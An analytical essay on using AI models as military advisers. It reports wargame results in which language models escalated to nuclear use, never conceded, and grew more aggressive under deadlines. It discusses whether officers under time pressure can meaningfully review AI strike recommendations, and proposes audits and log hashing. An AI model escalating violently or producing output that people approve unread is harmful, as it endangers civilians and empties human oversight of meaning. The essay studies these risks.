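At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Gemini once deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. These results do not show that an LLM would advise a president to make the same choices.

The game encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game, so conceding was usually a losing move. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The models played leaders, not advisers who have to persuade someone else. No people played the same game for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 study in which earlier LLMs were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.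 *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English and asks whether another language could strengthen restraint.

A simulation can nevertheless show that a model's restraint is unreliable. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches against other models, and its median highest action per game was 175. In games with a deadline, that median was 900 and it won six of eight. The deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have considered it cautious. A military considering an LLM as an adviser should therefore test it under deadlines and on more than one kind of crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes scenarios on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

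### A fuller record than a human staff leaves

Supporters of such systems can plausibly argue that they record more than an ordinary human staff does, since most staff discussions leave only brief minutes or nothing at all. The Cuban Missile Crisis was unusual because President Kennedy taped meetings with his advisers, leaving a record of 260,000 words. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, three times as many, but over 21 games. An average game produced about 37,000 words, a seventh of the Cuban record.

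The structure of the record may be more useful than its length. Payne stored 90 items of data for each turn, including every forecast, recorded before the outcome was known. He could then calculate that Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, and that GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. A staff that doesn't write down its forecasts can't discover such a bias. An auditor can also rerun an LLM with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a meeting. And software can check every target against the no-strike list, even when a tired officer might forget.

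A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The value of that assurance depends on whether commanders have time to examine what they approve.

### Approval under time pressure

Payne's models wrote about 1,200 words per player per turn. An officer who reads 240 words a minute would need five minutes to read a record that long. In an eight-hour shift without a break, the officer could read 96 such records, with no time to check them against a photograph or a map. If the program made 300 recommendations in that shift, the officer would leave at least 204 of the records unread.

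In the warehouse example, suppose the colonel opened a 1,200-word file 80 seconds before approving the strike. The colonel can't have read all of it, but may have been following the target for weeks. The times in the log are a reason to question the colonel about the decision, but they don't prove carelessness.

Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people might come to rely on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with little thought, leaving the AI effectively in charge. The Pentagon's revised doctrine similarly warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary on Mail.ru. But the doctrine also expects AI to speed up operations and envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If an action goes ahead unless someone objects, the monitor's silence could mean either approval or a failure to review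 it, as with an unchanged row in HUD's spreadsheet.

Delay can also lead to deaths, for example when drones are approaching a base. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. Officials must treat delay as a risk and generally complete legal reviews within ten days, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Neither account mentions the same requirement for approvals. The memo covers permission to use these systems, not individual shots, and leaves the rules for using them unchanged. But a rule that required signed explanations only for rejecting strike recommendations would favour approval, as HUD's instructions to its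 reviewers favoured repeal.

A military could measure how carefully its officers review AI recommendations by adding faulty ones to an exercise, such as one that lists a clinic's coordinates as a target. If officers approve 6 of 20 faulty recommendations, the log of real approvals is weak evidence that they review carefully, even if the log is complete.

### Who may read the record

Both the 2020 principle and the directive require transparency only toward "relevant personnel". A refused borrower gets a letter with reasons, but neither document provides for a similar explanation to the family of someone killed in a strike.

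Outsiders can't easily check the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. It is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, also says the Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but does not say whether AI played a part. To learn whether the school was on a no-strike list, outsiders depend largely on what the investigators publish.

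Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit waivers. It also noted that the Pentagon's directive on these weapons does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who obtained the no-strike list would know where to hide weapons. If the enemy knew that a colonel could approve strikes expected to kill up to three civilians, it might keep four at every depot to slow approvals. Publishing the full record soon after a strike is therefore unrealistic, but people with security clearance, such as an inspector general or congressional committee staff, could examine it. They would need to be independent of the commanders whose decisions they review.

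The Pentagon could also give a court or a congressional committee a daily hash of its log, which would make later changes to the log detectable without revealing the targets.
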